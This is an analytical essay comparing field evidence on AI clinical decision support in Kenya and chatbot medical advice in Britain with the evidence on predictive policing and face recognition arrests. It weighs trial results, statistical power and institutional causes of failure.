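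From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The study's headline count is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the written notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main part of the study, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

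OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The doctors rating the visits saw only the notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

### What changed when coaching began

The first month was an induction period, with training at the start but no active effort to increase use. In March, Penda began coaching. Experienced colleagues at each clinic gave officers weekly feedback, managers tracked how often officers left a red alert unresolved, and each officer could see how their rate compared with their peers'.

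| Reduction in errors with the tool | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

These figures seem to show that coaching at least doubled the benefit for diagnosis and treatment, but a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that chance could explain either change.

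The officers' response to red alerts is better evidence. The software also graded the control group's records, without showing those officers the results. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing officers the alerts had made little difference. After coaching began, the rate fell to 20% among officers who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

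During the first month, Penda also revised its instructions to the model so that alerts would not call for tests the clinics lacked, and fixed a fault that had slowed the replies. Early that month, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after the software issued several red alerts recommending a breathing check and oxygen. Alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them. The study cannot separate the effects of these repairs from those of the coaching, but neither required a better model.

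### Effects on patients

Korom and colleagues found no clear benefit to patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. Patients' later behavior was also a misleading measure of quality, because those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they were satisfied to get the medicine they wanted.

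A separate randomized trial began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, analyzed 9,347 patients of 103 officers at all 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. Six Kenyan family doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because symptoms persisted or the officer had missed a diagnosis.

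Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients were in the group with the tool and 24 were in the group without it.

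The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult helped patients, but it could easily have missed a small benefit. It was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Failures were so rare that even a perfect tool could have prevented only about 20 per 1,000 patients.

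The tool did improve the officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, according to the doctors' assessment of the records. The doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% safe and appropriate and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Officers therefore left good advice at least partly unused more often than the model gave bad advice.

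The earlier study included coaching and found no clear benefit to patients, so coaching might not have produced the missing benefit in the trial, which added no incentives for officers to use the tool. The trial's control group may also have performed better than usual. Korom and colleagues found that officers with the tool learned to avoid triggering red alerts, and any who later joined the control group could have kept those habits.

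### Members of the public using the same kind of model

The British experiment gave language models to people without medical training. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 participants, selected to match the demographics of British adults. They read scenarios that doctors had written, such as one about a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted, and decided what might be wrong and what to do. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth could use any other method, and usually chose a search engine.

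The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the models identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action, such as calling a doctor, 56% of the time. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. People who used a search engine instead identified the condition more than 40% of the time.

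The transcripts show how information got lost. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o correctly advised immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient. Participants often did not know which facts mattered and tended to give only a few at a time. Some ignored a correct diagnosis, and many had trouble telling good advice from bad when a reply contained both.

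Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory conducted the study, told Science News that the problem was "interaction with people" and not medical knowledge. That fits the results for identifying conditions, where accuracy was about 60 percentage points lower with a user than with the model alone. It fits the choice of action less well. If every participant had passed on the whole scenario and followed the model's advice, the share choosing the right action would have risen only from about 44% to 56%. Models made the remaining errors even with the full scenario, so better communication would not have fixed them.

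### User failure or model limit?

A doctor told only of a "terrible headache" would ask how it began. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, points out that clinicians work out diagnoses from incomplete and disorganized information every day. The participant who wrote "terrible headache" can be blamed for leaving out details the chatbot could not know, but the information a model has in a conversation depends partly on the questions it asks. A missing fact that looks like an information limit in one message can therefore be a model limit over the whole conversation.

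Many chatbots have asked users few questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people brought their own health questions to two AI systems. The ordinary one asked no questions in 90% of its first replies, compared with 4% for the one its developers had designed to seek context.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models in July 2026 with four scripted patients whose first messages sounded vague or harmless. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. With a short instruction to ask about urgency first, the models did this in none of the conversations. However, one patient who complained of vomiting turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin dose. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked this patient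 about chronic illness or medication in its first reply.

The study was small, with one run per case and condition, but *CARE-Bench* (2026) found a similar weakness. Even with extra prompting, models recognized only about a third of the cases where they needed more information. The instruction Hua and colleagues used is hard to classify as technical or organizational. It left the model unchanged, and any company offering a medical chatbot could add one like it.

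No one seems to have published a rerun of the Oxford trial with newer models and human participants. Tests of models on their own give mixed results. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement in newer ones. A more recent test found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in more than half of emergencies.

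In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the ChatGPT Health test forced multiple-choice answers and suppressed clarifying questions. They tested five other recent models with both exam-style questions and ordinary patient messages, and concluded that the format caused the failures. A model can look worse in a test than it would be in use if it can't ask questions, or better if the test gives it a complete written scenario.

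Models designed to take a medical history may do better with real people. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors watching the conversations never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The study, done at one hospital, had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the patients would have done better with a doctor or an ordinary chatbot.

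The Oxford result looks more like a limit of the models, and of the products built on them, than a failure of the users. Penda could coach its officers to respond to alerts, but a company can't train the whole public to know which symptoms matter, so a public product has to work with incomplete descriptions. Better questions from the model would not help everyone, because some participants received the right diagnosis and rejected it.

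### Hard simulated cases and ordinary clinics

AI systems can now do much better when they choose their own questions. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases in the same study, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) had reported that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

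These scores make it hard to argue that AI lacks the diagnostic ability to help a clinic. The simulated cases also required gathering information, which the Oxford test of the models alone did not. But the answers in a simulated case come from a prepared file. A real patient may misunderstand the question, forget a symptom or leave before the test. The clinic may not even have the test, which is why Penda had to revise its instructions to GPT-4o.

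Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because late advice was less useful, particularly once an officer had explained the treatment to the patient. A system that diagnoses more accurately could therefore help less if it took several minutes to reply.

The mix of patients also differs. Most patients in the Kenyan trial had infections or fevers, and treatment failed in only about 2% of cases, so there was much less room for improvement than on a set of very hard cases. A correct diagnosis helps only if someone acts on it, and Penda's officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts that the doctors reviewed. MAI-DxO might outperform GPT-4o in the same clinics, but its simulated score does not show by how much, or whether patients would recover more often.

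### What a comparison group adds

A clinical officer in Nairobi told reporters that AI Consult had helped her find an infant's heart defect and that without it the child "would have just gone home" (Michigan Public, 2026). Someone who read only her story would judge the tool very differently from someone who read only about the infant who died after the unheeded alerts. Both events matter, but neither shows how often such things happen or what would have happened otherwise.

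Penda's random assignment lets us estimate what would have happened, on average, without the tool. Because the software also graded the control group's visits without showing officers the alerts, Korom and colleagues could compare how often the same kind of problem remained with and without a visible alert. In the first weeks, showing officers the alerts made almost no difference, which a review of the alerts alone would have missed.

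The Oxford researchers could make a similar comparison because they knew the full scenario behind every conversation and could see which facts were missing. They also knew that the same models usually identified the condition when they had all the facts. With real patients, a transcript may show a wrong answer without showing which facts the patient left out.

Both studies varied the users or their support much more than the model, so they don't show how much a newer model would help. Penda could measure this with a substitution test, because it designed AI Consult to run on any language model. It could give half of its officers a current model and the other half GPT-4o, and keep the alerts, response times and coaching the same for both groups.

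## Predictive policing

Predictive policing uses statistical models to forecast crime so that police can act before it happens. Some systems forecast where crime will happen, and others forecast who will be involved. Los Angeles had both kinds. Courthouse News describes PredPol, which used crime reports to identify risky city blocks, and LASER, which helped police identify people likely to offend.

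Police usually can't check a crime forecast they have acted on. If an officer visits the predicted block and nothing happens, either the forecast was wrong or the visit prevented a crime. The most useful evidence therefore comes from trials and from forecasts that police did not act on.

### How records become a list

PredPol's founders helped develop a model of places that borrows from the study of earthquake aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, divide a city into boxes 150 meters square and calculate the expected rate of crime in each box n at time t:

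λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the box's background rate, which the software estimates from a year of crime reports. The sum adds risk for each earlier crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of the crime. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and the extra risk fades at the rate ω. The software ranks the boxes and puts the top 20 on a map for each shift.

Chicago police spent ten years and $3.8 million in federal grants on models that estimated who would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or offender in a shooting, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models*. The earlier model, the Strategic Subject List, gave people scores of up to 500. A second step adjusted each person's score using other people's records, including those of anyone arrested alongside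 them. View From the Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook* describes a young man with the maximum score whom police had never arrested for a violent crime or gun possession.

### Shreveport's null result

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the first published randomized trial of predictive policing from June to December 2012. Three districts used forecasts and three matched districts did not. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood of RAND evaluated the trial in 2014.

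Each month, the department's analysts estimated the chance of a property crime in each cell of a grid of 400-foot squares. The model had seven inputs, including recent property crimes, vandalism, juvenile arrests and the presence of people on probation or parole. The map showed cells with a 40% to 60% chance in orange and cells with a higher chance in red, and officers on overtime patrolled both. The control districts also paid for overtime patrols but sent them to clusters of recent crimes, so the trial compared a forecast with an ordinary crime map.

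Property crime fell by about 40 offenses per district with the forecasts and 24 without them, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 has a standard error of 54, so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly 120 fewer crimes per district to 90 more. The researchers suggested three possible reasons for the lack of a clear effect.

The first is that the trial had too little statistical power. It covered six districts for seven months, so crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A smaller but worthwhile benefit would probably have gone unnoticed.

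The second is implementation failure. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on tactics but never did. In two of the forecast districts, which shared a command, pairs of officers concentrated on the marked cells, ignored routine calls and asked residents about property crime. In the third, officers patrolled alone, answered calls and concentrated on drugs and truancy. Overtime dropped from about 1,200 hours a month to about 400 as officers fell ill, went on leave or chose other overtime. In one district, few of the cars available during the Louisiana summer had air conditioning.

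During the first four months, property crime in the two districts with more intensive patrols fell by 35% relative to their controls. The third district showed no significant change. The program may have worked where officers carried it out, but nobody had assigned the tactics at random, and the two groups of districts had diverged by as much several times in the previous five years. Crime also stayed down in September and October, after patrol hours had dropped.

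The third explanation is theory failure, meaning that the forecasts may have added too little to what police already knew. The marked cells hardly changed from month to month, and officers who saw a new map said they already knew where the hot spots were. When the department checked its model against late 2011, only 20% of the marked cells had a crime within the month, although the model had given each at least a 40% chance. Only 25% of red cells had one, when at least 60% should have. Recalibrating the model would correct the predicted chances without changing which cells ranked highest.

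The study had low statistical power, so its null result is weak evidence against the forecasts. The forecast map did not change, which is a more serious problem because even perfect implementation would have sent officers to blocks they already knew. The districts that used the forecasts spent 6% to 10% less on special operations and the extra analysis, but partly because they could not find enough officers.

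### Los Angeles and the analysts

Mohler and colleagues kept the tactics the same and changed only the source of the map. Each day in three Los Angeles police divisions, a crime analyst and the aftershock model separately chose boxes to patrol, and officers received one of the two sets at random. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. The trial covered 510 division-days between November 2011 and January 2013.

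The model forecast crime better than the analyst did. In the Southwest division, the model's boxes contained 4.7% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles on days when officers had the analyst's boxes, and the analyst's contained 2.1% on days when officers had the model's. Random boxes would have contained about 1%. In two divisions in Kent, England, where officers received neither set, the model also did better, by factors of 1.4 and 1.7.

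The effect on crime is much less certain. The paper reports that patrols using the model's boxes reduced crime by 7.4%, while patrols using the analysts' boxes had no significant effect. The 7.4% is relative to estimated crime with no directed patrol, and the paper tests separately whether each kind of map had any effect. A rough comparison of the two estimates, using their published standard errors, suggests that chance could easily explain the difference.

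The random draw also allows a simpler comparison, using the paper's own counts.

| Division | Crimes per day with the model's map | Crimes per day with the analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Daily counts ranged from 1 to 18, so these averages could hide a real difference of a few percent. But they do not show that the better forecasts prevented more crime.

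Another weakness of the 7.4% figure is that it comes from comparing days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less, and officers went there when they had time to spare. They would have had less time on days with many crimes, so crime could be lower on days with more patrol time even if the patrols prevented nothing.

The paper discloses that two of its seven authors co-founded PredPol and five held stock in it. The random draw and the concealed source of the maps limit how much this conflict of interest could have biased the accuracy results, but it could still have influenced which comparison the paper emphasizes. In March 2019, an internal police audit found too little data to tell whether PredPol had reduced crime in the city, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported.

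A trial in Philadelphia varied the police response instead. Among districts with access to the forecasting software HunchLab, some told officers about the predicted areas at roll call, others sent a marked car and others sent an unmarked one. Jerry Ratcliffe and his colleagues found a reduction in property crime with the marked cars but no meaningful reduction with the other responses. The usefulness of the same kind of forecast therefore seems to have depended on what officers did with it. However, the predicted areas had so few crimes that the trial had little statistical power, and the researchers doubted that the benefit was large enough to affect crime across a district.

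### Forecasts that nobody used

Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, paid $20,500 for their first year of PredPol. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of its predictions from 2018 with reported crimes, and fewer than 100 matched. Captain David Guarino said, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." According to records, officers were in only 129 of the 23,760 predicted locations at the right time, and officials called even those visits coincidences. However, a former Plainfield sergeant claimed on PredPol's website to have trained more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted locations.

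The success rate of less than 0.5% is low partly because the software made about 80 predictions a day in a city with about one relevant crime a day. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counts 336 such crimes. If each had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been 1.4%.

A more informative measure is the share of crimes the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. The Markup calls its performance only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems too harsh for robberies and serious assaults. Each day's boxes for those crimes covered at most about 4% of Plainfield's six square miles, and each box was active for less than half the day. They still predicted 20 of 139 crimes, or 14%, though an officer who knew the city's busiest corners might have done as well.

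Plainfield's neglect of the software fully explains why it had no effect on patrols. But a best-case estimate suggests that even diligent use would have prevented few crimes. If officers had visited every box and prevented every crime that matched a prediction, they would have prevented 34 crimes in ten months, one for every 700 visits. At 20 minutes a visit, the average in the department's records, that is more than 230 hours of patrol per crime. This estimate leaves out any crimes the patrols might have deterred nearby. The company told police in Elgin, Illinois, that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

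### Chicago's list of people

Chicago piloted the Strategic Subject List in 2013 by giving local commanders the names of 426 people it considered most at risk from gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, the RAND researchers who had studied Shreveport, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). They found that people on the list were no less likely to be victims of a shooting or homicide than similar people not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list as a source of suspects, and found it unclear what officers were supposed to do with the predictions.

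Of the 405 people killed in Chicago in the year after the pilot began, only three were among the 426 on the list, so it missed more than 99% of the victims. People on the list were still killed at about 47 times the average rate for the city of 2.7 million. That ratio is very uncertain because it is based on three deaths, and any list of young men with long arrest records would probably have a high rate too. Even so, because killings are rare, a list can identify people at unusually high risk and be wrong about more than 99% of them, as this one was. Most sepsis alarms are false for the same reason.

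The program then grew, and one version covered 398,684 people, according to Filter, a magazine that reports on drug policy. Filter also reports that police singled out people on the list for aggressive enforcement and tougher prosecution. A press analysis in the AI Incident Database reports that the designers dropped gang membership and drug arrests from a later version. Gang membership may have predicted so little because nearly 65,000 people in Chicago had a gang affiliation on record.

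The department ended the program on November 1, 2019, and the inspector general published a review the following January. The review's criticisms included unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and a lack of controls. The unreliable scores point to a technical limit, while the poor training and lack of controls point to organizational problems. The 2013 pilot also had both kinds of problem. The list missed almost all the victims, and commanders had no clear plan for helping the people it did identify, which a better model would not have fixed.

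### How predictable are people?

The inspector general complained that the scores were unreliable, which raises the question of whether any model could have done much better. The best-known evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, the competition to predict how children would be doing at 15. Salganik and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* that 160 teams predicted six outcomes. Even the best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a simple model with four inputs.

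None of the six outcomes was a shooting, so the result does not set a limit on how well shootings in Chicago can be predicted. But a shooting is much rarer than a bad school grade, and it may depend on a chance meeting or on where a bullet goes. Some of the difficulty is unpredictability, but some may be an information limit, since a social worker might know about a new feud that appears in no arrest record.

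In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan make a broader case against systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They list seven recurring flaws, including limits to accuracy, training data that differ from the people the system is used on, and a mismatch between what the system measures and what its users care about. One of their objections is that even an accurate prediction does not show which intervention will help. Chicago's commanders, for example, had the names of people at risk but no proven way to keep them from being shot.

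The usual reply is that someone has to make these decisions anyway, so a model only has to be better than current practice. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) supports this with a simulation based on New York bail cases. In it, an algorithm could have cut crime by people awaiting trial by about a quarter without jailing more of them, or cut the number jailed by about 40% without increasing crime. There is similar evidence from Los Angeles for predicting where crimes will happen, since the model correctly predicted twice as many as the analyst, though it still missed 95% of them.

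This reply works best when the decision is unavoidable, as when a judge must release or detain someone. Chicago did not have to rank hundreds of thousands of people. The acceptable error rate also depends on how the prediction is used. If 1% of the people on a list would otherwise be shot, offering all of them a job or counseling wastes some money, but stopping and searching all of them burdens 99 people for each one at risk.

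Places are easier to predict than people because crime concentrates in the same blocks for years. The Markup cites a Seattle study in which 4.5% of blocks accounted for half of reported incidents over 14 years. The Los Angeles model made use of this pattern. In Southwest, 97% of its boxes stayed the same from one day to the next, compared with 27% of the boxes chosen by the analyst, who tended to follow recent crimes. Much of the model's advantage may therefore have come from keeping its boxes in the same places. The trial's accuracy tests compared the model with crime maps of the previous three and seven days. A simple count of the past year's crimes would have been a harder test.

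### What crime records leave out

A model trained on crime reports predicts reported crime, which can differ from actual crime. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 burglaries, and victims report 60 in one and 40 in the other. If police assigned patrols in proportion to the predictions of a perfectly accurate model of the reports, the first neighborhood would get 50% more patrols. The model's measured accuracy would still be excellent, because the test data contain the same reporting gap.

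According to The Markup, fewer than half of violent and property crimes in the United States in 2022 were reported to the police, and a 2012 government report found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes than white and higher-income ones. An earlier investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black, Latino and low-income neighborhoods in 38 cities. Differences in reporting and differences in crime could each account for part of that pattern, but the records alone cannot separate the two.

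Officers who spend more time in a neighborhood may record more offenses there, which raises its forecast and brings more patrols. The risk of this feedback loop is greatest for offenses that police discover themselves. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. It would have sent police to Black residents' neighborhoods at about twice the rate of white residents' neighborhoods, although survey data suggested similar drug use in both groups. The Los Angeles trial used burglaries and vehicle crimes, which victims usually report, so the loop should have been weaker there.

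RAND responded to concerns about discrimination by noting that Shreveport's model had no demographic inputs. However, juvenile arrests and the addresses of people on probation partly reflect where police have been active, and leaving out race does not remove that influence. This is an information limit, which independent data such as surveys of crime victims could reduce.

### Police use since 2025

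PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology company that already owned HunchLab, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's code for predicting crimes.

Forecasting continues elsewhere. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that at least 33 British police forces had used predictive tools, 32 of them to make predictions about places and 11 about people. In August 2025, the British government announced plans to produce a map by 2030 forecasting where crime is likely in England and Wales. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, but the ban does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen.

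Researchers have reported higher accuracy for newer models on past records. *Event-Level Prediction of Urban Crime Reveals a Signature of Enforcement Bias in US Cities* (Rotaru et al., 2022) forecast crimes in Chicago a week ahead in areas about 1,000 feet across, with an AUC of about 0.9. That score is hard to compare with the 4.7% in Los Angeles, where the boxes were smaller and the forecasts covered half a day. A model can also get a high AUC by separating high-crime areas from low-crime ones, which experienced officers can do without software.

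A police force could test whether a current model prevents more crime than an analyst by repeating the Los Angeles trial on a larger scale. If the model's true advantage were 4%, roughly the gap between the two estimates in Los Angeles, a division with eight crimes a day would need about 2,500 days of data for an 80% chance of detecting it. Ten such divisions could collect that much in less than nine months.

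## Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Unlike most crime forecasts, a face recognition result is something police can check, by finding out whether the person in the matched photograph was at the scene. Even so, American police have arrested at least 14 people after a search returned the wrong face.

### How a search works

Face recognition software uses a neural network to convert each photograph of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers. Two photographs of the same person usually have similar embeddings. Police submit a probe image, often a still from a security camera. The software compares the probe image's embedding with that of every photograph in a database and ranks the stored faces by similarity.

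Police can set a threshold, the minimum similarity score a face must reach to appear in the results. The *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls a search with a threshold "identification" and one without "investigation". In an investigation search, the software returns the closest faces even if the resemblance is weak, and a human examiner decides whether any are worth pursuing.

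Large databases make lookalikes hard to avoid. Suppose a stranger's photograph has a probability p of scoring above the threshold, and the database holds N strangers. If the scores are independent:

Expected number of false candidates = N × p

Chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a database holds 12 million strangers and each has a one-in-a-million chance (p) of being falsely matched, a search returns 12 false candidates on average, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. To reduce that chance to 1%, p would have to be about one in 1.2 billion, and a threshold that strict would also exclude some correct matches. These figures are the same whether or not the right person is in the database. If he is absent, every candidate is wrong, and the best may still look very much like him.

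### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police later arrested Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. His lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union give his side's account in the *First Amended Complaint* (2023). The store's cameras had filmed the thief from above, at a distance and in poor light, with a baseball cap shading his face. Detroit police did nothing for five months, then asked the state police to run a face recognition search. Detroit had no rules at the time on how clear an image had to be for such a search.

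Jennifer Coulson, the state examiner, cropped one still and ran it through two algorithms, one made by NEC and the other by Rank One. Both searched the same collection of driver's license photographs and mugshots. Each returned 243 candidates, according to her sworn testimony in *The videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2023). Williams was ninth on Rank One's list and absent from NEC's. A search of an FBI database returned nothing.

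Coulson compared facial features by eye and chose Williams. She knew he was missing from NEC's list but did not act on this, and no protocol required her to. The colleague who reviewed her choice saw only the final report, not the lists of candidates. The matching photograph came from an expired license. The ACLU says Williams's newer license photograph did not come up as a likely match.

The report that went to Detroit carried a prominent warning that it was not grounds for an arrest. Detective Donald Bussa put Williams's current license photograph in a six-photo lineup. No store employee took part, including the salesperson who had spoken with the thief face to face for about 25 seconds. Bussa showed the lineup to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. Another detective had already told her about the face recognition match. She compared the photographs with a still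 she had brought and picked Williams.

Bussa wrote the warrant request the same day without disclosing that the contractor was not an eyewitness or that the image was poor. A sergeant from the timekeeping office, who had no investigative experience, approved it, and then a prosecutor and a magistrate did too. In January 2020 police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. The ACLU says he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft.

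### What a different algorithm would have changed

Comparing the two lists is a small substitution test. If Michigan had used only NEC's algorithm, Williams would not have been a candidate. But NEC's list also had 243 people on it, and Coulson might have chosen another innocent man. Nobody has established whether the thief's photograph was in the database. If it was not, the best possible result was an empty list.

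The poor image was an information limit, and a better algorithm might have rejected it as too poor to search. Changing the organization would have been a surer remedy, because even with the same image and the same 243 names, a detective who checked where Williams had been that day would have had no reason to arrest him. Institutional friction was therefore the main cause. Confidence in this conclusion is high because, although much of the account comes from Williams's lawyers, Coulson's testimony supports the part about the search.

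Detroit then changed some of its procedures. Police told Michigan Public that they had written a policy requiring three independent sign-offs (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). In a later case, in February 2023, all three levels of review approved a wrong lead. The same court's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how an examiner looking for a carjacker's accomplice narrowed 73 candidates to one, Porcha Woodruff, and a second analyst and a manager agreed. The victim, who had spent hours with the real accomplice, picked Woodruff from a lineup.

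Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her, and the officer in charge realized at once that she was the wrong person. Police had another lead, because the man they found driving the stolen car had recognized the accomplice's picture and said she was a Facebook friend. Michigan Public reports that the judge called the arrest troubling but ruled for the officer because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

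Detroit's police chief, James White, said the software had done what it was designed to do, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The department blamed the lineup. That explanation is fair but incomplete, because the software's design contributed to the problem with the lineup. A search finds the person who most resembles the suspect, so a witness who then chooses that person from among less similar faces adds little independent evidence. Automation bias may also have affected the reviewers.

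### The 2024 settlement

Williams's lawsuit ended in June 2024 with the court's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), which the court can enforce for four years. Its main rules for Detroit police are:

- Police may not hold a photo lineup unless reliable evidence other than the search links the suspect to the crime.
- A search result plus a lineup identification is not enough for an arrest or a warrant request.
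- Only people who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup, and the officer who presents it must not know which photograph shows the suspect.
- Examiners must disclose flaws in the probe image and how many other photographs of the same person the database holds.
- Two commanding officers must approve any arrest or warrant request that follows a search.

Detroit also had to train its officers and audit its cases back to 2017. Police told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that they had finished the audit but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

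The Detroit Police Department ran 115 face recognition searches in 2020, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) shows that only one of the nine produced a lead and that none broke the rules. In 2020, 60% of requests produced a possible match. Examiners may have become more cautious, though nine searches are too few to be sure.

There have been no publicly known wrongful arrests from Detroit's face recognition searches since the settlement, but that is weak evidence that the rules work. If the city ran about 100 searches a year from 2019 to 2023, its three known wrongful arrests amount to 0.6% of searches. At that rate, the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would be expected to lead to about 0.2 wrongful arrests even under the old rules.

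### Better algorithms and continuing arrests

Face recognition has become much more accurate. NIST reported in 2018 that the best algorithms failed to find a person who was in its mugshot database in 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for one of NEC's algorithms. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says it cut its errors in NIST's visa and border test by more than 40% from its 2025 entry.

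The miss rate measures how often the software overlooks someone who is in the database. Wrongful arrests come from the opposite error, matching a photo to the wrong person, and an investigation search will return people other than the one in the photo however low the miss rate is. NIST cautioned in 2020 that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people. Seven of Detroit's nine probe images in 2025 came from security cameras.

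*More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, written by Yu and Wessler for the ACLU, lists 14 known cases, with one to three arrests each year from 2019 to 2025. The AI Incident Database adds the case of Jason Vernau, whom Miami police jailed for three days in 2024. In April 2025, police in New York arrested Trevis Williams, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

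A January 2025 Washington Post review of police practice found that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by facial recognition software without other evidence, according to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025). It also found that in most cases the police had failed to gather basic information such as alibis. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* took these findings as proof that the police were at fault.

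If algorithms keep improving and wrongful arrests continue, the institution looks responsible. But there are three other possible reasons for the steady count.

Police use of face recognition may have grown. If searches doubled while wrongful arrests stayed the same, the risk per search would have halved. No national count of searches exists, and local trends differ. Kansas City plans to put face recognition cameras on buses, according to *A city's push for facial recognition on public buses ignites debate* (McMurray, 2026). *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice* (Blake, 2026) reports that Milwaukee's police have stopped using the technology.

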